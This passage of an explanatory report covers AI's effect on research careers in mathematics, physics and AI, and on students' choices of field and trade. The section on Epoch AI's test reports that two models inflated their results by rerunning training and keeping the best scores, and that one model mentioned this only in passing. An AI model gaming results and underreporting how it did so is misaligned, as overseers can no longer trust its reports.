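Guo's rule would be especially hard on beginners, because AI improves every few months. A proof that counts when a student starts a doctorate may no longer count by the time they apply for jobs. Weinreich's rule depends on honest disclosure but gives people a reason to avoid it. Live discussion is the hardest of the three to fake, since a committee can ask why an assumption is necessary or what happens without it.

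Asking applicants to explain their theorems could also restore much of the information about ability that theorems alone no longer provide. In the earlier example, AI enabled 55 of 100 applicants to prove a major theorem, though only ten of the 55 were exceptional. Suppose the department asks all 55 to explain their theorems, and nine of the ten exceptional applicants and nine of the other 45 do it well. Half of the 18 who pass are exceptional, compared with fewer than a fifth of the 55.

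If each applicant spends two hours with three professors, the department needs 330 hours of professors' time to fill one post. Departments already interview the few people on their shortlists. Until now they have used publication lists to draw up those shortlists, and they lack an equally quick replacement. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues wants journals to reject any paper without a video lecture by an author. Hiring committees could watch these lectures too, although AI can write the script.

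David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gives an example of what publication lists miss. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he says he never wrote down his best theorem, but announced it in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) imagines papers written mainly to help people understand the subject, with a machine tracking its progress.

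Tao has suggested giving people who check and explain AI proofs some of the prestige that used to go to whoever proved a theorem first. Weinreich doubts this would work. He notes that Tao's own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas that AI had generated. He compares a mathematician in that position to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without understanding either. An oral examination would expose the novice, so the analogy is an argument for live questioning as well as against rewarding written explanations.

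### Problems for students

The respondent who proposed video lectures also asked the community to keep giving doctoral students small projects, even when ChatGPT could do them. A supervisor can start doing this immediately, and the student would still learn from the work. Reserving an unsolved problem for a student is much harder, because everyone else has to leave it alone, including companies that solve hundreds of problems at a time. If someone else solves the problem first, the student needs the department to count the work anyway.

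Supervisors who allow AI have some guidance. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), Pavel Etingof advised beginners to use AI to learn more mathematics. In October, a group of symplectic geometers published recommendations for doctoral students and supervisors. According to Torres, their central principle is that researchers should decide which questions matter and check all of AI's results themselves.

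Weinreich writes that the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. His decision keeps students from training with him for a career they may not get, but it also leaves one fewer supervisor for those willing to take that risk.

### Joining AI companies, or refusing to work with them

Tsimerman then announced that he was taking academic leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Ken Ono, who gave the warning at Berkeley, had already left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, according to Quanta Magazine. The Leiden authors acknowledge that such moves are appealing because companies offer high pay and computing power, while universities are short of money and many academic jobs are insecure. But hiring famous professors does little to help unknown postdocs.

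AI can also undercut researchers who work on it. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without insights from such study, and he writes that this has removed one of the group's main motivations.

Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He opens with an experiment from July, in which Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system called Danus a problem that Cheng had just solved in an unreleased paper. According to Cheng and two co-authors, Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper. Weinreich accepts that the technology works, but rejects the idea that mathematicians must therefore use it. He argues that because mathematicians control hiring and refereeing, they can make avoiding AI a sensible career choice.

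About 150 mathematicians wrote to him, which led to the Association for Human Mathematics. It had about 700 members by late September. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at MIT, told Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that many people had come to see the relationship between mathematics and AI companies as harmful and short-sighted. Tasmin Chu, another opponent, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), wants separate journals for machine mathematics and no cooperation with AI companies.

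Others prefer to influence the AI companies by working closely with them. On September 21, nine leading mathematicians formed a group to advise the companies. Such closeness carries risks, because the companies also fund some of the work meant to assess their products. Weinreich reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the First Proof project, which tested their models. The project's directors took no pay, but some of the money went to research grants for its referees. Torres raises a similar concern about the Simons Foundation's program, because OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the discussion of standards for judging AI.

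### Can new norms protect paid posts?

Better hiring criteria can help a department choose someone who understands mathematics over someone with a long list of AI-assisted papers, but they don't create more posts. Neither does reserving posts for people who avoid AI, because a department can only reserve posts that its university has agreed to fund.

Hollywood's unions made studios pay actors for the days of work a digital replica replaces. Mathematicians don't have similar leverage over AI companies, which can prove theorems without anyone's consent. Journals could refuse AI results until someone who understands them has written them up, but Weinreich himself points out that the companies can publish without journals.

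Understanding AI proofs could still occupy many people. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts needed 100 hours of a specialist's time, the total would be 72,200 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. The respondent who proposed video lectures suggests that the companies hire people to edit their papers, which would create jobs and ensure that somebody had read the proofs. So far the community project to repair them relies on volunteer mathematicians.

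New norms that reward good teaching might protect jobs indirectly, because a department that hires people who explain things well may find it easier to defend its budget. Such norms would do little to protect research jobs that involve no teaching.

The norms have a better chance of protecting what mathematicians value in their work, such as proper credit and the freedom to choose their own problems, than of protecting their livelihoods. According to an essay in Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, one of the 25 medalists, chose mathematics on learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Mathematicians can agree among themselves to preserve the playing, but their income depends on students, universities and taxpayers. Juhász notes that pure mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies, and those agencies now have a cheaper source of theorems.

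## Scientists and AI researchers face automation, 2026

Mathematicians may be an early case of what will happen to other researchers, or they may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof but can't check most other research. So far AI seems to have affected theoretical physicists almost as much as mathematicians, and laboratory scientists much less. The effect on AI researchers is harder to judge, because their employers report that AI does a growing part of the work, but AI has done badly when left to answer a new research question alone.

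### Why it helps if a computer can check the answer

Besides helping developers to train models, a reliable check lets users run a model on the same problem many times and keep only what passes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − 0.99^n

or about 99 percent for 500 attempts. With a proof checker such as Lean, nobody has to read the 495 or so failures. But suppose the check lets through 1 percent of wrong answers. About five right answers and five wrong ones will then pass, so half of what reaches the researcher is wrong.

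Theoretical computer science is in much the same position as mathematics. Its results are also theorems, and OpenAI's release of more than 700 solutions in October covered both fields. In most of science the final check is an experiment, which takes time however clever the software is. If AI makes a share f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

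times as fast. Take a biologist who spends 60 percent of a project growing cells and waiting for equipment, and 40 percent reading, analyzing data and writing. If AI makes the second part ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. For a mathematician who spends 95 percent of a project thinking and writing, the same AI would make it 6.9 times as fast. i-SCOOP, an online publication, finds the same limit in a Google DeepMind paper on the path to superintelligence: even fully automated researchers would have to wait for physical results.

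| Field | What can confirm a result | What AI can't easily hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A proof checker | People's understanding of the proof |
| Theoretical physics | Recalculation, sometimes an experiment | Experiments, where they are possible at all |
| AI research | Test scores, which vary by chance | Training runs |
| Laboratory science | Repeated experiments | Cells, animals and equipment |

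Slow experiments limit the pace of discovery, but they do less to protect laboratory jobs. If AI takes over nearly all of biologists' reading and analysis, a laboratory can run the same experiments with fewer people. It will keep everyone only if it can afford to run more experiments.

### Physicists lose the calculations

In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for unpublished results and turned them into a test. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes the contributions as minor but real findings that each take a top physicist about a day. By September the leading models could solve about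 60 percent of the problems. When the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent.

Raju's team gave Astra the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, and it pointed out subtle errors in several of them. After the team rechecked the answers, Astra had 49 out of 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, according to the Chinese science outlet 果壳 in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). Its score rose from nearly 90 to 98 percent, a difference of four or five problems, so perhaps one in ten of the experts' answers was wrong. Raju felt shock, excitement and fear, slept badly for several nights, and doesn't plan a second edition of the test.

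People had already solved all 50 problems, so the test can't show whether AI picks good questions. Raju thinks AI has nearly reached the ceiling on well-defined calculations that people can do, and that anything harder is open research. But young physicists build their intuition by doing those calculations, and Raju has paused taking doctoral students.

The cost comparison is also bad for beginners. One young mathematician gives the example of a $40,000 annual salary. At that rate, a postdoc's working day costs about $160, more than 50 times as much as Astra's answer. A physicist still has to pose the problem and decide whether to believe the result, and a new problem has no known answer to check it against.

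果壳 puts physics some six to 12 months behind mathematics. AI has no widely recognized major discovery in physics yet. OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, passed expert review, but it proved something physicists had already assumed. Others have used Astra to work out a new proposal for quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. No experiment or proof checker can test that proposal at present. This may protect the jobs of physicists who work on such questions, although it doesn't show that people are better at them. Human theories of quantum gravity can't be tested at present either, and universities have still hired people to work on them.

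Physicists posted about 30 percent more papers on high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. If the number of jobs stays the same, a hiring committee will learn less about a candidate from each paper, as in mathematics. 果壳 also describes papers that are harder to read and colleagues who are more guarded with each other. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, thinks language models could both help and harm the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

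### How much of their own work AI companies have automated

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The figure for March was 1 percent, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The story also reports that in August AI worked alongside people on more than 90 percent of the research and fully autonomously on none of it.

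Claude's share could reach 26 percent even if people led as much research as before. For example, if people led 99 of 100 projects in March, and in August they still led 99 while Claude led another 35, Claude's share would be 26 percent. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running on its main internal platform at any one time that month, so the total could plausibly have grown by a third. The figure also calls for some caution because a model judged whether a model or a person led the work.

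The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

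METR also tentatively guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would be 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It's also unclear how far a result based mostly on tasks with clear answers applies to messier work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

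In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. DeepMind had automated some components of the work, but people remained involved.

On November 29, the Financial Times published an interview with DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

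The two statements are less contradictory than they look. DeepMind released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so the chief executive was talking about a later period. AI can also help a lot with parts of a project without shortening the whole, and a chief executive has more reason to sound impressive in an interview than in a safety report. Still, the difference between the companies may be real. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

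Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, suggests that so much automated coding produces only a moderate speed-up because researchers' other work is a bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes to that other work and nothing speeds it up, even instant coding can at most double the pace of research. This is Kwa's personal analysis, and some of his colleagues dispute it. If he is right, much of the extra code that AI writes at Anthropic does little to speed up research.

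### AI does the engineering and misses the discovery

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Tests of complete projects suggest that AI is much better at engineering than at research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents were given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, although they also knew better than anyone what a good answer would look like.

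Epoch AI ran a similar test with a measurable goal. It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*.

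The 15 percent is the stricter of two estimates. In a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, Owen and Bye (2026) write that Sol achieved 35 percent on a generous reading, but that its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier techniques. They conclude that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, so its 2 percent is best treated as zero.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A company that used these models as researchers would need people to check every result.

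Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, also fell short of its score. Fable 5 fell short even when the team gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea is apparently only one of the obstacles.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, though. Researchers publish the ideas that work, and a typical human project with the same budget might also have failed. If one project in ten matched the published method and the other nine achieved nothing, the average human project would achieve 10 percent of the published gain, less than Sol did. Epoch AI used only one human paper, so a test that used several papers and had people attempt the same task would be much more informative.

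AI does better when it can choose the question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let a coding agent choose the topics of five papers, which it completed on a laptop with no research input from people. Other AI models judged all five at or near workshop level, the level at which researchers present early or smaller results. An agent that picks its own question can pick one it can answer, and AI reviewers that see only the finished paper are easier to satisfy than people who have spent months on the problem.

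AI's judgment about research may be improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this first as a test of whether Claude could choose better than the researcher, then as a measure of how often it matched the researcher's judgment. The latest score could therefore mean either that Claude usually chose better than the researcher or that it still disagreed with the researcher about a third of the time.

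### Fear, hiring and funding

Brandenberger and colleagues asked young mathematicians whether they fear losing their jobs to AI, but no large survey in 2026 seems to have asked scientists in general. The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic. It found both hope and concern (Anthropic, 2025), but the respondents build the technology and work for a fast-growing company. According to Winsome Marketing, one employee wrote in 2026 that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", and that on other days everything breaks and they no longer understand what they have been doing.

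Forecasts from inside the field have also moved quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt among those who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027. His projection relies on a few months of ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the date is too uncertain for a researcher to plan a career around.

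No public hiring figures yet seem to isolate AI's effect on postdocs, research assistants or industry researchers. As in mathematics, uncertainty about federal funding explains the fall in American doctoral admissions better than AI does. That uncertainty doesn't easily explain why Raju, who works in India, decided to stop taking students, but his decision alone doesn't show a wider trend.

One could separate AI's effect on jobs from that of funding cuts by comparing theoretical with experimental physics. If theory posts fell by 20 percent and experimental posts by 15, a difference-in-differences estimate would put AI's effect at five percentage points. That could understate the effect, because experiments need expensive equipment and a budget cut may hurt them more. AI could then be eliminating theory posts even if they fell no faster than experimental ones. Comparing countries with and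 without cuts would help, as would counting how many research assistants each new grant pays for.

### Using agents, or changing fields

Many physicists have responded by using AI heavily. 果壳 reports that they have Claude and GPT models reproduce published papers, look for mistakes in old ones and work on several parts of a problem at once. This may help established researchers most since, unlike new students, they already have more questions than they have time to pursue and know which answers look wrong.

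Some physicists work for AI companies instead. *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, reports that many people at Anthropic trained in physics, including its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist. The founder of one Chinese internet company now makes a point of interviewing physicists for AI jobs. But Anthropic's founders left physics years before AI could do a physicist's calculations, so their careers show that physics skills transfer to AI work but not that fear is driving physicists out of their field.

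A theorist who wants work that AI can't speed up might sensibly move to experimental or applied research, but there is no good evidence yet that many are doing so. The move takes years of training, and laboratories need money for equipment as well as salaries.

AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems under control and preventing them from doing harm, attracts researchers who worry about more than their own jobs, such as the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. But safety work may also be automated. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, a figure the company calls conservative. The share was 12 percent in the research that AI carried out itself, so Anthropic was already handing safety work to Claude at least as readily as other research.

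## How career advice for young people has changed

Since the 2010s, career advice for teenagers has shifted from learning programming to learning AI tools, and then to learning a trade such as plumbing. Researchers who move into AI safety already have a degree and usually a salary, but teenagers have to choose a subject without either.

### From programming to plumbing

In the 2010s the usual advice was to learn to code. President Barack Obama encouraged young Americans to do so in a December 2013 video. After the recession of 2007–2009, families wanted degrees that led to well-paid jobs, and MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how universities put up buildings and hired staff to meet the demand. Enrollment in four-year computer science programs rose 56 percent, from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024. Connor Diemand-Yauman,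 who co-runs a nonprofit that helps low-wage workers move into technology jobs, now thinks students have realized that the advice to learn to code "has expired".

After ChatGPT came out, young people were told to learn AI tools. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told graduates in Taipei in May 2023 that they might lose their jobs to someone who was expert with AI. He still held that view two years later (Burleigh, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks Huang's view is too optimistic, because in most jobs one person with an AI assistant could do the work of several. In an interview released on June 16, 2025, he recommended plumbing instead. He expected it to be "a long time" before AI was as good as people at handling physical objects, NDTV reported.

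Huang also recommends the trades, but his reason is the demand for workers to build data centers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said plumbers and electricians would earn "six-figure salaries" building them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026). Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom will create 'six-figure' construction jobs* quotes him saying salaries had nearly doubled. In May he repeated the message to graduates of Carnegie Mellon University. Nvidia's chips go into those data centers, so a shortage of electricians costs the company sales. His argument could still be right, but unlike Hinton's, which holds until robots can do plumbing repairs, it holds only while companies keep building data centers.

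In February 2026, the market strategist Albert Edwards advised young people to skip university and learn a trade, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

University careers services give less dramatic advice. The University of Florida's *Breaking Down the Data* (2026) tells staff that employers increasingly value skills, experience and adaptability over grades. It relies on surveys by the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE). Employers told NACE (2025) that applicants should come to interviews with examples of problems they have solved.

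### Should anyone still start a doctorate?

In September, the mathematician Ken Ono warned an audience at Berkeley about the future of the profession and told them, "You need to brace." Quanta Magazine reports that one listener was "not entirely sure what our takeaway is supposed to be." The complaint is fair, since a second-year doctoral student couldn't tell from Ono's warning whether to quit.

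Pavel Etingof's advice to beginners and the symplectic geometers' recommendations for doctoral students make sense only if people keep starting doctorates. But Jacob Tsimerman and Suvrat Raju have stopped taking students for now, which itself discourages young people from starting one.

Students in a funded doctorate mainly give up time and the pay they could have earned elsewhere. The degree can still suit someone who would be glad to have spent five years on mathematics even without an academic job afterward. Pursuing a doctorate to become a professor was already risky, and AI has made the chances of success harder to estimate.

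### What students are choosing

Most young Americans have not followed Edwards's advice. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) points out that enrollment has stayed steady even though public opinion of college has worsened. In a Pew survey covered by Fortune (2025), about 55 percent of Americans gave colleges poor ratings for preparing students for well-paid jobs. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment still rose by 2.4 percent in fall 2025 and by another 0.6 percent in fall 2026.

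Students have changed subjects instead. These are the latest changes, from National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026):

| Change from fall 2025 to fall 2026 | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate programs | −10.4% | +2.0% |

The final figures, due in January, may differ because about 46 percent of institutions had sent in data. But the drop in computing enrollment is too large to be a quirk of the sample, and it has sped up. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* reported a 7.7 percent drop at four-year colleges in the equivalent early estimate a year before. Fortune (2026) makes the acceleration look sharper by comparing an 8.4 percent drop in spring 2026 with a 3.6 percent drop the previous fall. According to the National Student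 Clearinghouse, the 3.6 percent figure covered one type of college and was the smallest of several declines that fall, when graduate programs lost 14 percent.

Even so, computing remains a popular subject. Four-year programs had 206,442 students in 2025. A further drop of 12.4 percent would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

Degree counts lag behind students' choices of major. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*), but most of those graduates probably chose the subject around 2024. Carleton College in Minnesota gives a more recent picture, because its students choose a major by the end of their second year. It has 73 computer science majors among its seniors and 34, less than half as many, among its juniors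 (MarketWatch, 2026), though the college has only about 2,000 students.

Some students have switched to a neighboring subject. *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* (Loizos, 2026) reports that computer science enrollment at the University of California fell by 6 percent in fall 2025, with declines at every campus except San Diego, the only one to add an AI major that fall. Other students take a few computing classes alongside another major, a trend reflected in the title of ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). KSL's *At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble* adds that colleges are expanding AI teaching beyond computer science. The number of students who learn some programming may therefore have fallen much less than the number of majors.

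Enrollment figures can't show why students left computing. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, told MarketWatch that students worry about AI writing code and have also seen large technology companies lay people off. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* reports the job site Handshake's finding that 64 percent of pessimistic computer science majors cited generative AI as a factor, but this figure leaves out majors who weren't pessimistic. Computing also went through a boom and bust around the dot-com bubble, long before generative AI.

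Interest in the trades was growing before Hinton and Huang recommended them. University Business' *Community colleges, certificates shine as fall enrollment hits 3-year stride* reports that two-year students in mechanic and repair programs increased by 10.4 percent in fall 2025 and by 22.9 percent over two years. Since

1.229 / 1.104 = 1.113

they had already increased by about 11 percent the year before, when Hinton had yet to give his interview.

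More recently, growth at public two-year colleges that focus on vocational training slowed to 2.8 percent, or 24,000 students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). Texarkana College's *How do America's top trade schools rank?* reports growth of nearly 38 percent at vocational schools since spring 2021, but part of that growth is recovery, because the pandemic had depressed college enrollment in 2021.

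Enrollment in short certificate programs is growing faster. Community colleges had 767,662 certificate students in spring 2026, up 12.1 percent in a year, according to Community College Daily's *Certificate programs continue to lead enrollment growth*. Certificates cover many subjects besides the trades, and their low cost alone could explain much of their appeal. Public two-year colleges charge an average of $4,150 a year, according to Manchester Community College's *Students are increasingly choosing community college or certificates over four-year degrees*.

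Master's programs are losing some of their appeal. Their enrollment fell by 3.7 percent in fall 2026, the first year of new caps on federal loans for graduate students. The National Student Clearinghouse also sees growing competition from shorter, work-related courses. The number of international graduate students had already fallen by 4.3 percent in the spring.

The number of doctoral students fell by only 0.5 percent. That figure also changes slowly, because it includes everyone who started in earlier years. If doctoral programs had five equal entering classes, a 15 percent cut in new students would shrink the total by only 3 percent in the first year. No national count of mathematics students for fall 2026 seems to be available yet, and most undergraduates had chosen their colleges before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September.

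### Hiring of the class of 2026

Employers became somewhat more optimistic about hiring new graduates during the year. In the fall, NACE found hiring plans flat overall, with 25 percent of employers planning to hire more graduates and 15 percent planning to hire fewer. In the spring update, NACE's *Job Outlook* (2026), those shares had moved to 33.7 and 11.4 percent, and employers expected to hire 5.6 percent more graduates overall.

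La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (2026) reports that the spring survey had only 185 respondents, including about a fifth of eligible NACE members, and that 166 answered the question about plans. Even if those 166 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 33.7 percent would be about seven points. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* also describes a better market for new graduates and attributes the previous year's trouble mostly to a mediocre economy.

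The job market for recent graduates has improved but still isn't good. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. The rate was about the same in the second quarter, when 42 percent of recent graduates were underemployed, the Stanford Center on Longevity reports. Most underemployed graduates are in jobs that don't normally require a degree.

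### Is a trade a safe choice?

Evidence on which tasks AI can do favors the trades. Language models can't lay pipes, and stonemasons scored zero in 2023 ratings of how exposed jobs are to language models. The staffing firm Randstad also found that over three years demand had risen by 30 percent for construction workers, 25 percent for welders and 18 percent for electricians (Bove, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers*).

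According to the same article, electricians may struggle to find work once the data centers are finished, because other nonresidential building has few sources of growth. Data center construction itself slowed in 2025 for the first time since 2020, because of problems with permits and power supply.

*In the age of AI* (Alter, 2026) quotes Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic, who writes that young blue-collar workers in many regions earn six figures and that people with only a high-school diploma are now unemployed for shorter periods than college graduates. The second point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a period of unemployment can also end when someone stops looking for a job.

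Alter objects that bricklaying is a terrible job and cites a study of injuries from overexertion. In a year, masonry had 105 injuries serious enough to cause time off work per 10,000 full-time workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole. At a constant rate, a mason's chance of at least one such injury in 30 years would be

1 − (1 − 0.0105)^30 = 0.27

or 27 percent, against 19 percent for the average construction worker. Someone deciding between accounting and masonry should weigh that risk as well as the risk from AI.

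### Does it help to learn AI tools?

Learning AI skills probably helps, but it offers little protection by itself. NACE reports that employers required AI skills for 13.3 percent of jobs and 10.5 percent of entry-level jobs in late 2025. Graduates without those skills were therefore eligible for roughly nine in ten entry-level jobs, although employers may prefer AI skills without listing them as a requirement.

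AI skills are less useful for standing out once every applicant has them. Companies that adopted AI coding assistants hired fewer junior engineers, so knowing how to use these tools doesn't guarantee a job.

Judging what AI produces may be the more durable skill, and it depends on knowing the subject. SIEPR describes an experiment in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. Weaker entrepreneurs earned less with it than similar people without it, because they tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. Stronger ones picked out the suggestions that did. A student who drops accounting for a course in prompting could become less able to spot a bad spreadsheet.

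People may also have dismissed learning to code too early. SIEPR reports that online job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. Some of those jobs will be for experienced developers, and young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI still lags well behind. But students are leaving computing while demand for developers seems to be recovering.

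### Work with people

Hinton also recommends health care. He argued that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price, and people would want it. He is assuming an elasticity of 1, at which doctors' total working hours stay the same. If patients used only three times as much care, doctors would have three fifths as much work. Insurers and governments pay for much health care, so the amount used depends on their budgets as well as on what patients want.

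Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave another reason in the interview that Burleigh quotes. He thinks people won't want a robot nurse because they value human empathy. This preference protects a job even after a machine can do it, as long as patients or their insurers will pay extra for a person.

"Work with people" is too broad as advice. Customer-service workers talk to people all day, yet young people's employment in these jobs has fallen notably since ChatGPT came out. Hinton also counts receptionists among those at risk. Work seems safer if it requires being in the room, as nursing does, or if clients want a particular person they trust. Safe work can also pay badly, as it does for dishwashers, who scored zero for exposure to AI.

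### Get experience early

According to College Help Guide, 81.6 percent of graduates who had done an internship or similar placement were hired, compared with 40.7 percent of those with no work experience. This gap alone doesn't show that internships help, because employers choose their interns and may pick students who would have been hired anyway. For example, employers might hire 90 percent of strong students and 30 percent of others, whether or not they had done an internship. If 86 percent of former interns were strong students, but only 18 percent of those without experience were, the hiring rates would be about 82 and 41 percent even though internships had no effect.

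Internships probably have some effect, because practice gives beginners some of the tacit knowledge that employers want. But not all beginners can get experience. Michelle (2026), in *New Grads Struggle As Employers Raise The Bar For Entry-Level Jobs*, reports complaints from graduates that entry-level jobs increasingly require years of professional work. If the number of internships stays fixed, advising everyone to get one mainly changes who gets them.

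The Stanford Center on Longevity notes that family support gives young people time, and a student whose parents pay the rent can accept a badly paid internship that another student has to turn down. The advice published by the La Follette School also includes a request for employers to offer more internships.

### Study what you love

Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, told MarketWatch that a subject that seems to lead to jobs when students enter college often no longer does by the time they graduate. If so, a student gives up little by choosing a subject out of interest. This argument is strongest for students choosing between similar degrees at similar prices, and much weaker for someone comparing an expensive degree with a paid apprenticeship.

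Damia Sargent enjoyed programming in high school and started a computer science degree in 2023. Roughly half of her class left within the first year, but she stayed and graduated in 2026. Her interest in the subject may have helped her finish, but it hasn't yet led to a programming job. She now works as a cashier at a fast-food restaurant while she looks for work as a web developer. She has $96,000 of student debt, enough to pay for 23 years' tuition at an average public two-year college.

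### When many people choose the same refuge

Computing is an example of what can go wrong when millions of people hear the same advice. Students choose a field based on today's pay, but they reach the job market years later, together with everyone else who made the same choice. In what economists call a cobweb cycle, high pay attracts too many students, their arrival pushes pay down, too few students follow, and pay rises again.

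The same could happen to electricians. Suppose a region has work for 1,000 of them, and demand grows by 18 percent. If the number of electricians grows by 30 percent, 1,300 people will share work for 1,180, and each will have about 9 percent less than before. Office workers who retrain as electricians would add to the competition. If those who can't retrain have lost their income, they will also stop buying new kitchens, which would reduce the demand for electricians.

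The trades show little sign of crowding yet. Another 24,000 vocational students is a small number for a country the size of the United States, and many older tradespeople are retiring. Health care seems more likely to become crowded eventually. If health enrollment at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent a year for four years, it would rise 27 percent in total. Whether those graduates find work will depend largely on how much health care the country pays for.

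The cycle can also benefit students who choose computing when others are avoiding it. Aaron Reed, who runs the for-profit college Sargent attended, told MarketWatch that falling enrollment could eventually create a shortage of qualified computing graduates. Reed has a financial interest in enrollment, and AI could remove the jobs before any shortage appears, but similar reversals have happened before.

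### Planning for 2031

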